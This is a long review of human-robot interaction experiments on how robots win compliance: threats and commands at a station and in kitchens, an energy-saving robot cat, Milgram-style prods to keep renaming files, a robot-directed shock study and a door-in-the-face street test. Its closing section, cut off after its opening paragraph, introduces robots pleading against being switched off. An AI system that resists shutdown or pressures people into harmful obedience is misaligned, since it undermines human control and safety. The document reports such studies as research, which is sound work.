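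The kitchen study compared robots with two kinds of human, a member of the household and a paid domestic help. Participants accepted the threat, the pity, the jokes and the appeal only from the household member. The domestic help fared about the same as the robots on most tactics. At home, the speaker's standing in the household seems to matter more than being human, which fits the idea of legitimate power better than any special feeling about machines. But the speaker had only a small effect on how participants received the threat (6%), and participants imagined the two humans instead of seeing them on video. Of these participants, 40% pictured a partner or spouse and 27% a flatmate, whose threats they would probably know how to interpret.

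Looking human did not help the robots. At the station, participants rated Pepper both the most human-like and the most uncanny. Only the Roomba had an advantage, and only when it waited silently or nudged its way forward, which it is small enough to do without alarming anyone when it touches a suitcase.

### Power helps in public and hurts at home

After each tactic, participants said who had held the power, who had controlled the situation and who had got their way. At the station, they rated the robot as more powerful when it used negative tactics, and most powerful when it threatened. The more powerful they thought the robot was, the more willing they were to move. Among the negative tactics, each extra point on the five-point power scale quadrupled the odds of a more compliant answer.

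The relation reversed in the kitchen, where people who saw the robot as more powerful were less willing to move. For the positive tactics, each extra point of perceived power cut the odds of a more compliant answer by about three-quarters. Babel and colleagues interpret this as a difference in rights. In their view, a traveller is only a guest in the station, while the robot's owner resents any sign, even a polite one, that the robot is in charge.

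The order of the questions makes this less certain. Participants said whether they would move before they said who had the power. At the station, people who had just agreed to step aside may have rated the robot as more powerful because they had complied. That would not explain why the kitchen participants did the reverse. The scale, which ran from "completely the agent" to "completely me", may have been scored in opposite directions in the two studies, though nothing indicates that it was. A reversal this complete needs to be replicated before anyone bases a robot's design on it.

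Other comparisons between the station and the kitchen are also uncertain because the baselines and samples differed. The kitchen study used a humanoid robot called TIAGo instead of the CR700, the robot announced what it wanted before every tactic, and the participants were on average fourteen years older. Babel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the setting within one experiment. Each kitchen tactic had about 32 ratings, so the gap between 26% and 46% is six or seven people.

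The refusals are also hard to interpret, because the researchers did not measure reactance. The time pressure was the same for every tactic, so it can't explain why the command and the threat drew more refusals than the polite requests. Reactance might explain the difference, but so might disbelief, if people thought that a robot wouldn't really strike and that nothing would happen if they ignored it.

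### Asking first and ordering second

Babel and colleagues thought commands and threats had done too badly to study further. The group dropped the threat but kept testing commands, first by combining them with politer requests, as people do when they ask nicely and then lose patience.

The researchers moved the kitchen dispute into virtual reality. Fifty-seven people, mostly psychology students, sorted crockery onto a shelf under time pressure. When nine pieces were left, a humanoid robot about as tall as a person came in and said it would like to continue cleaning. It then made an appeal, reminded the participant that the owner would get a clean kitchen, or gave a command. If the participant hadn't stepped aside within ten seconds, it tried another of the three. The researchers tested all six ordered pairs. A control group heard only the announcement. Everyone went through the scene twice.

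The experiment recorded whether participants stepped aside or carried on sorting, so it measured behaviour, though in a simulated room. Overall, between 40% and 60% stepped aside, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the sequences. With only seven to nine people in each group, they could have detected only a very large difference. Some sequences containing a command had the highest rates in the first round, the reverse of what the online studies would suggest, but one person's choice would have shifted a group's rate by over ten points.

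In the first round, the ratings followed the earlier pattern. People found the robot more acceptable and more trustworthy when it opened politely than when it opened with a command, and both differences were large (Cohen's d of about 1). In the second round the differences disappeared. Participants may have got used to being ordered about, or a robot's command may offend mainly because it is unexpected. If either is true, one-off experiments overstate how much lasting resentment a blunt robot causes. Both rounds took place on the same day, so the data don't show whether the effect would return after a week.

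People who moved after the appeal alone rated the robot better than people who held out and then heard a command. This doesn't show that starting gently improves ratings, because the participants sorted themselves into these groups, and those who moved at once may have been more obliging.

In interviews afterwards, only 6% gave the robot's manner as the reason for their decision. Most of the others cited time pressure, costs and benefits, or whose job came first. 61% thought their own task was more important than the robot's, and 12% thought the robot's was more important. One woman said she gave way because the robot was so determined that it would otherwise have pestered her for another five minutes. Another had meant to move, balked at the command, and then moved when the robot rephrased it politely.

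### A robot that wants the lift

*A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) is the group's largest test of a command against an appeal, with 335 participants. Unlike the studies before it, this one measured reactance directly, using nine questions about anger and hostile thoughts.

Participants watched first-person videos in which they came home with heavy shopping to a high-rise with one small lift, and a delivery robot arrived to use the same lift. In the first round the robot said nothing. In the next it said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and in both cases added that it had to deliver food before it got cold. Participants then chose who should go first. Anyone who let the robot go first actually had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen.

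The researchers also told some people before the encounter that the robot was programmed to be submissive, and others that it was programmed to be dominant. After the participant had chosen, the robot either waited or got into the lift first, sometimes against the participant's wishes.

The command did worse on every rating, with people accepting the robot less, trusting it less and reporting more reactance. The effects were small. Based on the test statistics, the wording accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust and 4% of the variation in reactance, compared with 61% of the variation in trust in the station study. The difference is partly because the station study compared pleasant lines with a mix of threats, orders and other lines that people had already called bad, while this robot made one request in two tones and gave the same good reason in both.

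In all three separate comparisons by Babel and colleagues, more people yielded to the appeal than to the command. This suggests that the appeal was more effective at gaining compliance, although the researchers conclude that it was not.

| What people expected, and what the robot did | Appeal | Command | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected dominant, went first | 83% | 65% | .06 |
| Expected submissive, waited | 68% | 50% | .08 |
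| Expected submissive, went first | 62% | 56% | .63 |

Each comparison involves only about 110 people. If the comparisons are pooled and the groups treated as equal in size, compliance was 71% for the appeal and 57% for the command. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would appear in only one or two of every hundred such studies. This is a rough calculation made after the fact, but it agrees with the results from the station and the kitchen. An order from a robot probably does reduce compliance, but only modestly when the robot gives a reason.

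The command still worked better than silence. Without a request, between 34% and 48% of each group let the robot go first. The share rose in all six groups once the robot spoke, though not significantly in one of the command groups. The silent round always came first and both requests included the reason about cold food, so the rise may be due more to the reason than to either tone.

The best result, 83%, came from people who expected a dominant robot and heard it ask politely. Babel and colleagues take this as a sign that the public may need to grant robots more standing, though they also raise ethical difficulties, such as an older person who needs the lift. Alternatively, people told that a robot won't always yield may give in out of resignation more than respect, because they see no point in arguing. The politeness may also have come as a pleasant surprise.

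In this study, people who refused the robot's request and took the lift, only for the robot to get in anyway, reported far more reactance than people who let it go first. But the researchers measured reactance after the robot had overtaken them, so the anger may have come from being overtaken and not from the request. The refusals at the station and in the kitchen came before the robot did anything further, so this result doesn't show that those participants were angry.

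The lift study also asked how people would treat a human courier who behaved in the same way. In three of the six groups, significantly more people said they would have yielded to the human than to the robot, for instance 72% against 50% after a command. They said they would yield to the courier whether or not the courier asked, so a person seems not to need to ask, while a robot does. As in the kitchen study, participants only imagined the human. In *It Will Not Take Long!* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2022), 103 people dealt with a household robot over two sessions, and participants also said they would rather obey a command from a human in the robot's position.

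The type of robot may also matter. In an earlier lift experiment that Babel and colleagues summarise, a command worked when it came from a machine-like robot but not from a humanoid one. If this holds for cleaning robots, commands could suit those now in use, which mostly look like machines. The result also counts against the idea that a human shape gives a robot authority.

Fewer studies have used physical robots. Babel and colleagues report that ratings of acceptance and politeness were similar in an online study and a laboratory one, which lends some support to the survey results on liking. They do not extend this to compliance, because a robot's size, its speed and how close it stops to the lift doors could all affect whether people give way, and video conveys these poorly. *Assessing Pedestrian Behavior Around Autonomous Cleaning Robots in Public Spaces* (Raab, Miller and colleagues,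 2025) uses field observation, which can show how passers-by respond to the robots' current behaviour. To compare the effects of a threat and an explanation, researchers would need a robot that varied its wording at random on a real concourse, and someone to count who moved.

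## Energy-saving robots that disapprove or give orders

The robots that asked for the floor or the lift were mainly helping themselves. Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology instead had robots promote a goal that participants could share, saving electricity, while the participants programmed a washing machine. People used less energy when a robot criticised their settings, but got angry when a robot ordered them to choose particular settings. Cees Midden and Jaap Ham worked on both lines of research, so the contrast doesn't come from rival laboratories.

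### A cat's head that says "awful"

Feedback on energy use often fails because it comes once a month and covers the whole household, so people can't tell which habit to change. Midden and L. T. McCalley had earlier put an energy meter on the control panel of a washing machine, so that people saw the effect of each choice as they made it. The meter cut energy use by 18%, both in the laboratory and in the field. Midden and Ham then asked whether a robot could do better than a meter.

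*The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent* (Midden and Ham, 2014) reviews four experiments with the same set-up. In the first, 33 participants each programmed ten washes on a simulated washing machine, a copy of a model then on the market, choosing settings such as water temperature and spin speed. The researchers asked them to get the laundry clean using as little electricity as they could.

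Some participants got factual feedback from a small indicator that showed the kilowatt-hours. Others got social feedback from iCat, a Philips robot shaped like a cat's head that speaks and moves its lips, eyes and eyebrows. It could make six approving remarks, including "fantastic" and "good", and six disapproving ones, including "bad" and "awful". The disapproving remarks didn't announce a penalty or give instructions.

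Participants with the robot cat saved more energy than participants with the meter. People also changed their settings more after negative feedback than after positive feedback, and the difference was larger with the cat. The study was small, though, with 33 people in three groups of about eleven.

The comparison with the meter was also slightly unfair, because the meter gave only a number, while the cat told people whether that number was good or bad. That alone may explain why the cat did better. In the second experiment, some participants therefore got a judgment through color and sound, without a face. If a setting used more energy than the midpoint of the scale, the screen faded to red and back within three seconds and a buzzer sounded. The more energy the setting used, the darker the red and the louder the buzzer. Economical settings turned the screen green and set off a pleasant ring.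 Each participant now received only positive or only negative feedback.

People still saved more energy with the cat than with the meter or the coloured screen, which did not differ reliably from each other. People who heard only disapproval saved more than people who heard only praise, so disapproval doesn't need praise to work. The cat outperformed the buzzer, which suggests its remarks did not work merely by being unpleasant, because a loud buzzer is unpleasant too. But a spoken "bad" may also be easier to interpret than a reddening screen.

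The published accounts differ on whether negative feedback works better than positive feedback when no robot is involved. *A robot that says bad!* (2009), an early report of the two experiments, says that negative feedback worked better even when it was factual, though the advantage was smaller than with a robot. Midden and Ham write in their later review that this difference was not significant in the second experiment. Disapproval clearly worked better than praise only when a robot expressed it.

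### What the energy score leaves open

Midden and Ham worked out the effect of each remark from the choices on either side of it. In effect, they compared the energy that a setting would use with the energy that the person's next setting would use:

change = energy score of the next choice − energy score of the current choice

A negative score means that the person switched to a more economical setting after the remark. Scoring every choice on the way to the final programme yields a lot of data from few people. But it makes praise and disapproval hard to compare, because the cat praises economical settings and criticises wasteful ones, which leave more room for improvement.

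Suppose that someone ignores the cat and picks at random each time among four settings that use 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of energy. The cat criticises the 3 and the 4 and praises the 1 and the 2. After criticism, average use falls from 3.5 to 2.5 units, and after praise it rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Criticism would appear to save a unit each time and praise to waste one, even though the cat had no effect on the person's choices.

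The real participants were not choosing at random, since in the fourth experiment they moved to slightly more economical settings even after praise. Still, part of disapproval's advantage could arise this way, and so could Midden and Ham's impression in the second experiment that praise encouraged people to use more. The comparison between the cat and the coloured screen is more reliable, because a wasteful setting leaves the same room for improvement whether the cat or the screen reacts to it. The evidence that a robot's disapproval works better than a red light is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works better than praise. Researchers could settle the second question by comparing the total energy used by people who heard only praise or only disapproval.

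### When disapproval helps people save

The psychologist B. F. Skinner and others objected that people learn from negative feedback that they have gone wrong, but not what to do instead. Midden and Ham replied that it can teach them this if they soon face a similar choice. They tested this with 120 participants and sixteen washing tasks, which 27 other people had already sorted by similarity. Half the participants did similar tasks in a row, such as one load of woollens after another, and the other half did the same tasks in a mixed order.

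Disapproval again had more effect than praise, and its advantage was larger when similar tasks followed each other. The problem with the energy score doesn't easily explain that difference, because a mixed order should, if anything, make people swing more between high and low settings, which would exaggerate the advantage of disapproval in the mixed order. *A persuasive robotic agent to save energy* (2010) and *A persuasive robot to stimulate energy conservation* (2014) report the same pattern.

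It is easy to learn from criticism when using a washing machine, because it has few settings. Someone told that a hot wash is "awful" can choose a cooler one. Midden and Ham say that people in less structured situations may need extra cues about how to improve. Their reasoning also fits the language lessons in which students learned most from a punishing robot.

The fourth experiment tested a possible weakness of praise. Someone who wants both clean clothes and a low electricity bill has to trade one off against the other. If the cat says "fantastic", that person may conclude that they have saved enough energy and turn to getting the stains out. Midden and Ham asked some of their 73 students only to save energy, and the others to clean the clothes as well.

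The average change was −0.16 after disapproval and −0.05 after praise. Praise had less effect when people had two goals, while disapproval worked about equally well with one goal or two. The kind of feedback accounts for about 13% of the variation (partial eta squared, calculated from F(1, 558) = 80.6). The weaker effect of praise with two goals accounts for less than 1% (F = 4.9, p = .028). These figures are rough because each person made many choices, but they suggest that having a second goal mattered much less than whether the feedback was praise or disapproval.

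Midden and Ham write that they randomly assigned students to praise or disapproval, but the statistics suggest that each student received both. The test for the number of goals has about 59 degrees of freedom, in line with the number of people, while the test for the kind of feedback has about 558, closer to the number of choices. If so, the researchers had no separate praise and disapproval groups whose total energy use they could compare.

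All four results concern energy use. Midden and Ham don't report whether people found the cat annoying, trusted it or would have wanted one next to their own machine. The disapproving cat got people to comply, but they may have disliked it, just as people disliked the nagging robot in the kitchen.

### "You have to set"

In Roubroeks, Ham and Midden's *The Dominant Robot* (2010), participants also programmed a washing machine, but the robot gave them advice. The researchers varied whether the advice was highly or mildly threatening, and whether the robot's stated goal matched the participant's or conflicted with it. The goals would conflict, for example, if the robot's goal were to save energy and the person cared only about clean shirts. According to Babel and colleagues, the forceful wording began "You have to set" and the milder wording was a suggestion, which might read "You could set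 the temperature to 40 degrees."

Participants who got the forceful advice experienced more reactance. According to Babel and colleagues, these participants also reported more negative thoughts, and the difference grew when the robot's goal conflicted with theirs. Participants reported the most anger when the robot gave forceful advice and had a goal opposed to their own.

Opposed goals probably matter because they change what a person gives up by obeying. "You have to set it to 40" can pass for blunt help if the person also wants to save energy, but it asks someone who wants spotless shirts to put the robot's aim ahead of their own. The kitchen and station disputes all involved opposed goals, which may be one reason people reacted badly to orders there.

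Forceful advice also led to more "restoration", the last step in Brehm's sequence, in which people try to regain a threatened freedom. Reactance explained part of this effect, as forceful advice went with more reactance, and more reactance went with more restoration. But the researchers varied only the wording, not the anger. Someone who dislikes talking machines might score high on both anger and restoration for that reason alone.

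### Was it a threat, and did people obey?

Babel and colleagues are right that "You have to set" is closer to a command than to a threat in the everyday sense. Roubroeks and colleagues were probably using "threat" as reactance theory does, to mean any message that endangers a freedom, whether or not it mentions a penalty. Their experiment provides evidence about orders, but little about threats that name a consequence, such as the cleaning robot saying it would call security.

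Babel and colleagues also point out that the researchers did not report compliance rates for the two kinds of advice, which weakens the common summary that people don't comply with threatening robots. Babel and colleagues come close to that summary themselves, writing that the threat "did not lead to higher compliance" shortly before noting that the rates are missing. The finding on restoration gives some reason to expect that the forceful advice reduced compliance, but it doesn't show how many people set the machine as the robot told them to. Without that number, nobody can say whether the order reduced compliance or only made people angry while they obeyed.

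### The same social cues strengthen both effects

The Eindhoven group also tested in an online experiment whether it matters who gives the advice. Participants read energy-saving advice for a washing machine as plain text, with a still picture of a robot, or with a short film of the same robot. Both the picture and the film produced more reactance than the text alone, and controlling language also raised reactance.

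A later laboratory experiment, *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018), compared a non-robotic artificial agent with two versions of a robot. One version had a human-like face, spoke and blinked. The other also moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with feeling. The results suggest that more social cues cause more reactance, especially when people feel involved in the task.

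Social presence therefore seems to strengthen both persuasion and irritation. Disapproval is more persuasive from a robot cat with a voice and eyebrows than from a red screen, but advice is more irritating when it comes with a face and a voice. A designer can't assume that adding a face to a thermostat will only help.

Midden and Ham wonder whether people accept criticism more easily from a machine than from a person, because they have less reason to be defensive. Their results cast some doubt on this, since people reacted more strongly, for better and worse, as the machine became more like a person. None of the four feedback experiments included a human critic, so the question remains open.

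### Judging a choice or taking it away

Midden and Ham blame reactance on feedback that "constrains user choices", which hints at how disapproval differs from orders. The cat comments on a setting the person has already chosen. After hearing "awful", the person can turn the temperature down, change the spin speed or ignore the cat. An order such as "You have to set" comes before the choice and leaves one acceptable option. In terms of reactance theory, the order threatens a freedom, while the disapproval threatens it less or not at all, so people can treat disapproval as information about how they are doing.

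This explanation is plausible, but the difference is one of degree. A robot that says "awful" after every hot wash is in effect saying "don't wash hot". Neither disapproval nor an order literally removes the choice, since a person can ignore an order from a robot on a desk as easily as a remark. An order does go further, because it tells the person what to do next instead of leaving them to work it out.

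The two lines of research also differ in other ways, any of which could help explain the contrast.

| | Disapproval | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot says | A judgment of a setting: "awful" | An instruction: "You have to set …" |
| What the researchers compared it with | Praise, a meter or a coloured screen | Similar advice in milder words |
| The goal behind the message | Saving energy, as the researchers had asked participants to do | One that matched or opposed the participant's |
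| Main outcome | The energy use of the next setting | Anger, negative thoughts and restoration |

The difference in outcomes matters most, because the same robot could produce both sets of results. The cat may have irritated people who saved energy anyway, and the domineering robot may have got some people to change their settings even as it angered them.

The shared goal may also have protected the robot cat from a backlash. Someone who has agreed to save energy learns from "awful" that they are doing badly at their own task, while someone who doesn't care about energy learns only that the cat disapproves. If opposed goals make an order more irritating, they could also make disapproval more irritating, but the feedback experiments didn't test this because the cat's goal never conflicted with the participants'.

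None of these experiments tests the explanation directly, because none compares a judgment with an order in otherwise identical conditions. *The Influence of Social Cues and Controlling Language on Agent's Expertise* (2017) comes closest. In a game, an agent used more or less controlling language to try to get people to change their choices. Like the cat, the agent was reacting to a choice, but it was also pressing for a particular change. People found it more human-like when its language was less controlling, and they picked the version without a robot body as the most trustworthy adviser. However, both results are people's opinions of the agent, and the study had no condition in which the agent only expressed disapproval.

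Another possibility is that orders anger people because they come without a reason. *Don't touch that dial*, on smart thermostats that change their own settings, proposes that people will show more reactance when the device gives no justification. It cites an experiment in which people showed less reactance to a voice-controlled television's errors when the television showed that it had misunderstood them. If the lack of a reason causes the anger, "You have to set it to 40, because this load is hardly dirty" should cause less anger than the order alone, although it constrains the choice just as much.

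A direct test would need to measure anger and behaviour in the same people. Krpan and Dolan's *You Must Stay at Home!* did this for government messages during the COVID-19 pandemic, measuring reactance, intentions to comply and compliance itself in three studies. People found the commands threatening and felt angry, but that alone doesn't show whether they complied.

In one possible experiment, after people chose a washing machine setting, a robot would say nothing, call the setting wasteful, or order them to turn it down. Another group would get the order before choosing, and half of each group would have a goal that conflicted with the robot's. If people resent losing the choice, both orders should make them angrier than the disapproval does. If they mainly resent interference before they have decided, an order given after the choice should provoke little more anger than the disapproval.

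## Robots that keep asking after a refusal

The robots in the washing machine studies commented or gave advice, and people then did as they liked. A robot can also keep asking after someone says no. The kitchen robot that said its sentence three times got more people to say they would move, but it repeated itself before anyone could reply. To find out what happens when a robot presses someone who has already refused, researchers borrowed a method from the psychologist Stanley Milgram.

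In the 1960s Milgram told participants at Yale to give a learner a stronger electric shock after every mistake. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. About 65% of participants went all the way to the strongest shock, according to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*. When someone wanted to stop, the experimenter used up to four replies in a fixed order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on". Anyone who still refused after the fourth could leave. Researchers call these replies scripted prods. Because everyone who protests hears the same replies in the same order, researchers can compare how far different people go, or how far different experimenters get them to go. The replies escalate from a polite request to a command, but none threatens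 a penalty.

### Eighty minutes of renaming files

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, replaced the shocks with a tedious task. Participants at the University of Manitoba sat at a computer and changed the extensions of image files from .jpg to .png, supposedly to produce examples for a machine learning system. They could stop whenever they liked. James Young and Derek Cormier, two of the researchers, write in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that participants heard this twice and read it once. Anyone who tried to stop before 80 minutes received up to four prods. The first was "Please continue. We need more data." The second was that there wasn't enough data yet, and the third was that it was "essential" to go on. The last was "The experiment requires that you continue."

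Participants who kept objecting after the fourth prod were free to go, and those who went back to work but protested again later heard the first prod again. The script leaves out Milgram's "You have no other choice", which would have contradicted the instructions. Only the last two prods resemble orders. The first two give a reason of sorts, so someone who gave in to them was responding to a request that came with an explanation.

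The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half the participants and a Nao robot, the knee-high model used in the jelly bean game, for the other half. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, which quotes the paper, the robot sat on a desk and spoke in a child's voice while a hidden operator in the next room chose its words, improvising some of them. Its chest light blinked to suggest that it was thinking, which gave the operator time to react. The researchers told participants that they were testing the robot for the engineering department and described it as highly advanced.

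With the human, 86% of participants stayed for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot. Young and Cormier had expected people to more or less ignore the robot. The study was very small, as the percentages fit 12 people out of 14 and 6 out of 13. If those were the groups, the true share who would stay for such a robot could be anywhere from about a quarter to 70%, and with one more obedient participant in the robot's group, the difference between robot and human would no longer have been statistically significant at the .05 level.

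People argued with the robot as they would with a person. They offered compromises, reasoned with it, and reminded it that they were allowed to leave, and many then carried on renaming files. Some tried to avoid the work without openly refusing. People protested sooner and more often to the robot than to the human.

Participants' explanations afterwards make it hard to say whom they were obeying. Some thought the robot might be broken but continued anyway. Cormier and colleagues also describe people attributing the authority to a human instead of the robot, presumably the researchers who had put it there.

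### Other robots, the same files

In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, the Manitoba group (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) then compared robots with different bodies, a robot that people knew a person was controlling remotely, and a human. About half the participants continued for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or apparent autonomy, and suggest that its perceived authority matters more. This is weak evidence against the idea that people obeyed the Nao because it was cute.

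A Polish replication found a smaller gap between robot and human. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, had either a Pepper robot or a person supervise the renaming, and 63% of participants obeyed the robot while 75% obeyed the person. The prompting worked differently, though. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, the supervisor spoke up at any sign of reluctance, such as a pause of more than ten seconds, so participants could be prompted when they were only resting.

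People under the robot renamed 224 files on average, and people under the human renamed 355. The university also reports 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human, but these can't be simple averages over the same work, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take over five hours. A few people who nearly stopped working may have raised the robot's figure. The file count is the safer measure, and it shows that people did less work for the robot. The obedience rate misses this difference because a participant can satisfy "please continue" by staying in the chair.

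### A coach who always wants more practice

In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021), participants searched blurry radar images for enemy vehicles and practised until they felt ready for a test. A coach named Alex gave feedback after every image. The screen showed invented scores that were always slightly above the pass mark, so participants had good reason to move on to the test. Alex objected to the first four attempts to move on, beginning with "Please continue with practice" and ending with "Your performance is sufficient. However, it is absolutely essential that you continue with practice." The fifth attempt ended the session, and no test took place.

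In this experiment, the robots ran on a program with no hidden operator, and the human coach followed the same script. The researchers totalled the time people kept practising between their first and fifth attempts to leave. They ran the experiment with 60 civilians, then with 91 US Air Force Academy cadets, all of whom had military training.

| Coach | Civilians, extra minutes | Cadets, extra minutes |
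|---|---|---|
| Human | 22 | 28 |
| Nao | 10 | 9 |
| Modified Roomba | 10 | 11 |
| Baxter, about six feet tall | not tested | 8 |

The difference between the human and the robots was large among both cadets and civilians (Cohen's d between 1.4 and 2.3). The differences among the robots were small enough to be due to chance. A tall robot did no better than a vacuum cleaner with a camera on its back, and cadets gave the robots no more time than civilians did. Half the civilians had a coach on a screen instead of in the room. They left somewhat sooner, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and only after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before trying to leave.

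It took four prods to get the ten extra minutes of practice. With the Nao, civilians looked at about 28 more images, or roughly one more round, since the program stopped after every 25 images to show a score and ask whether the participant wanted to continue. Two people, both with the Roomba, did not continue at all. The researchers point out that they had no group without a coach, so nobody knows how much longer people would have practised without being pressed.

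### Electric shocks on a robot's orders

Renaming files and looking at radar images hurt nobody else. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) returned to Milgram's shock procedure. They used the shortened version that ethics rules now allow, which stops at 150 volts, the tenth button on the generator, instead of Milgram's 450. A professor instructed 20 participants, and a humanoid robot instructed another 20.

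Of the 20 people instructed by a professor, 18 pressed all ten buttons, as did 18 of the 20 instructed by a robot. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that the two who refused the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at button 8. Konrad Maj, who supervised the experiment, believes it is the first to show people willing to harm another person because a robot told them to.

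The data support the striking finding that nearly everyone would obey a robot in this procedure. It is much less certain that people obey a robot as readily as a professor. When 90% obey the professor, the robot has almost no room to do better, and with 20 people per group the study could miss a true gap of nearly twenty percentage points. The shortened scale could also hide a difference. If people stop obeying a robot sooner than a human, they might do so at 200 or 300 volts, which the researchers could not test.

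Ninety percent of people would shock a stranger for a robot, but only half would rename files for one. The shock task has ten buttons, each only a little worse than the one before, and is over quickly. The file task lasts eighty minutes, which gives people many chances to leave. An obedience rate therefore depends as much on where the researchers ended the task as on the robot.

### Encouragement to take risks

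None of these experiments included a silent robot, so they can't separate the effect of a robot's prods from the effect of its presence. *The Robot Made Me Do It* (Yaniv Hanoch and colleagues, 2021) did include one. The study's 180 students played a computer game in which each key press inflates a balloon a little and adds a penny to a temporary bank. Players can take the money at any point, but if the balloon bursts first, they lose the money for that balloon.

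A third of the students played alone. Another third had a robot in the room that gave the instructions and then stayed silent. The rest had a robot that also urged them on, with remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" These students pumped more and burst more balloons than the others. The silent robot made no reliable difference compared with no robot. After a burst, students in the other two groups became more careful, while those with the encouraging robot kept taking as much risk as before.

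So the robot's words had an effect, and its mere presence did not, at least not a detectable one. But the advice wasn't bad. In the standard version of this game a balloon is equally likely to burst at any of 128 pumps, so a player who plans to stop after n pumps can expect

average winnings = n × (1 − n/128) pennies

Average winnings are highest, at 32 pence, for players who stop at 64 pumps, and most players stop long before that. Someone who normally stops at 30 wins 23 pence on average, and going up to 40 would raise that to about 27.5. The encouraged students did earn more, so listening to the robot helped them, as Pepper's correct hints helped people in Toronto. The experiment does not show whether they would keep listening if the robot were costing them money, which is what matters to anyone worried about robots in casinos.

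### Asking for too much first

A robot can also follow a refusal with a smaller request. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this door-in-the-face technique with human requesters in 1975. The first request is so large that nearly everyone declines. The second then looks like a concession, and people tend to return concessions. When a different person made the second request, the advantage disappeared, as expected if people are returning a concession to the person who made it.

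Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?*, tried this with a humanoid robot in a pedestrian street in Goslar, Germany. The robot asked 53 passers-by to help international students get to know German culture for two hours a week over two years. When people said no, it told them they could also help at a single two-hour event. It asked another 49 people only about the single event. The table compares the results with those of Cialdini's first experiment and a later replication by Genschow and colleagues, both of which used human requesters.

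| Requester | Agreed to the large request | Agreed to the small one after refusing the large | Agreed to the small one when asked it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (Cialdini's first experiment) | 0% | 50% | 17% |
| Human (Genschow and colleagues) | 5% | 51% | 25% |
| Robot (Büttner and colleagues) | 25% | 23% | 51% |

The robot's two-step request probably did not severely reduce compliance. Only 23% of people who refused the large request agreed to the small one, against 51% of people who heard only the small request, but that comparison leaves out the quarter of people who accepted the large request and would presumably have accepted the small one too. Counting everyone who agreed to either request, compliance was 42% after the two-step request and 51% after the single one, a gap that could easily be chance (p = .34). Büttner and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence the technique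 works for a robot.

The study also provides little evidence that the technique fails. Several participants said they had only wanted to test the speech recognition and had answered yes or no at random. The robot's wording also made it easy to agree, since it asked people to say yes if they could imagine helping "in principle", and nobody had to turn up anywhere. The 51% agreement rate was already about as high as the technique usually achieves between people, which left little room for an increase. The researchers suspect that the university's good reputation in the region helped persuade people. They plan to repeat the study with the original wording and a human comparison group.

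### The robot's insistence or the university behind it

In nearly all of these experiments, a university had invited the participants, introduced the robot and vouched for it, so people who carried on may have been obeying the university. Two findings suggest this. Some participants in Manitoba traced the robot's authority back to a person, and the robot's shape and size made little difference, as we would expect if its authority came from the university. People also do odd things for robots that don't insist. Büttner and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants watered a plant with orange juice because a robot had asked them to.

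But the university can't be the whole explanation, because it backed the human experimenters just as firmly, and people stayed much longer for them. Some of the difference may be embarrassment, since it is more awkward to walk out on a man in a lab coat than on a toy-sized machine. The Toronto experiment, where a robot in charge persuaded people less than one presented as a helper, also suggests that a robot doesn't automatically have the same authority as whoever runs the session.

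Another possibility is that people continued because they shared the research's purpose. Some social psychologists argue that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with science and wanted to be good subjects. "We need more data" appeals to that motive, and a participant who believes in the research may hear it as information. The early prods would then be closer to a logical appeal than to pressure. It therefore matters how far the prods had escalated when people gave in, which an 80-minute total doesn't show.

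Adding a group without prods would help by showing how many people stay anyway. Moving the study out of the university would also help. When Milgram moved his experiment, which used a human experimenter, from Yale to a shabby office building in Bridgeport, the share of people who went to the end fell from 65% to 48%. The closest robot study is a field study, Agrawal and Williams's *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, in which about 60% of people followed a robot's instructions without having been told it had any right to give them. People who obeyed found the robot less aggressive than people who refused did. That may mean that people obey robots they aren't afraid of, or that they preferred to think well of the robot after obeying it.

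### Discomfort and trust

The researchers observed plenty of discomfort but measured little of it. People in the Manitoba experiment obeyed reluctantly, and Cormier and colleagues call the task "uncomfortable and highly tedious" in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, an earlier report of the experiment. Participants in the coaching study talked back to the robot, sometimes in strong language, when they thought nobody was listening. Several complained afterwards that the coach's feedback hadn't helped them. Haring and colleagues suspect that the unhelpful feedback weakened the robots' authority, because people forgive machines less readily than humans for being useless. They had no scale for anger or trust, so they can't say whether the fourth prod annoyed people more than the first.

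Researchers often treat compliance as a sign of trust, but this is risky. Some people renamed files for a robot they believed was broken. They can hardly have trusted it, yet their obedience would have looked the same in the results as if they had thought the robot knew what it was doing.

Each experiment also lasted only one session, so any resentment the robot caused had little chance to show. The slow work of people renaming files in Maj and colleagues' study may be an early sign of it. In the coaching study, though, people who kept practising for a robot were about as careful and accurate as those who did so for a human. They thought the practice would help them pass a test, whereas renaming the files helped only the researchers.

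## Robots that plead on their own behalf

In the insistence experiments, the robot asked people to keep working for the sake of a study or a test. Robots can also plead for themselves. Researchers have had robots object to being switched off, being handled roughly and destroying something they had built. These are appeals to pity, like the "poor cleaner" line at the station, but here the person can see what refusing will do to the robot.

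### "Please do not switch me off!"

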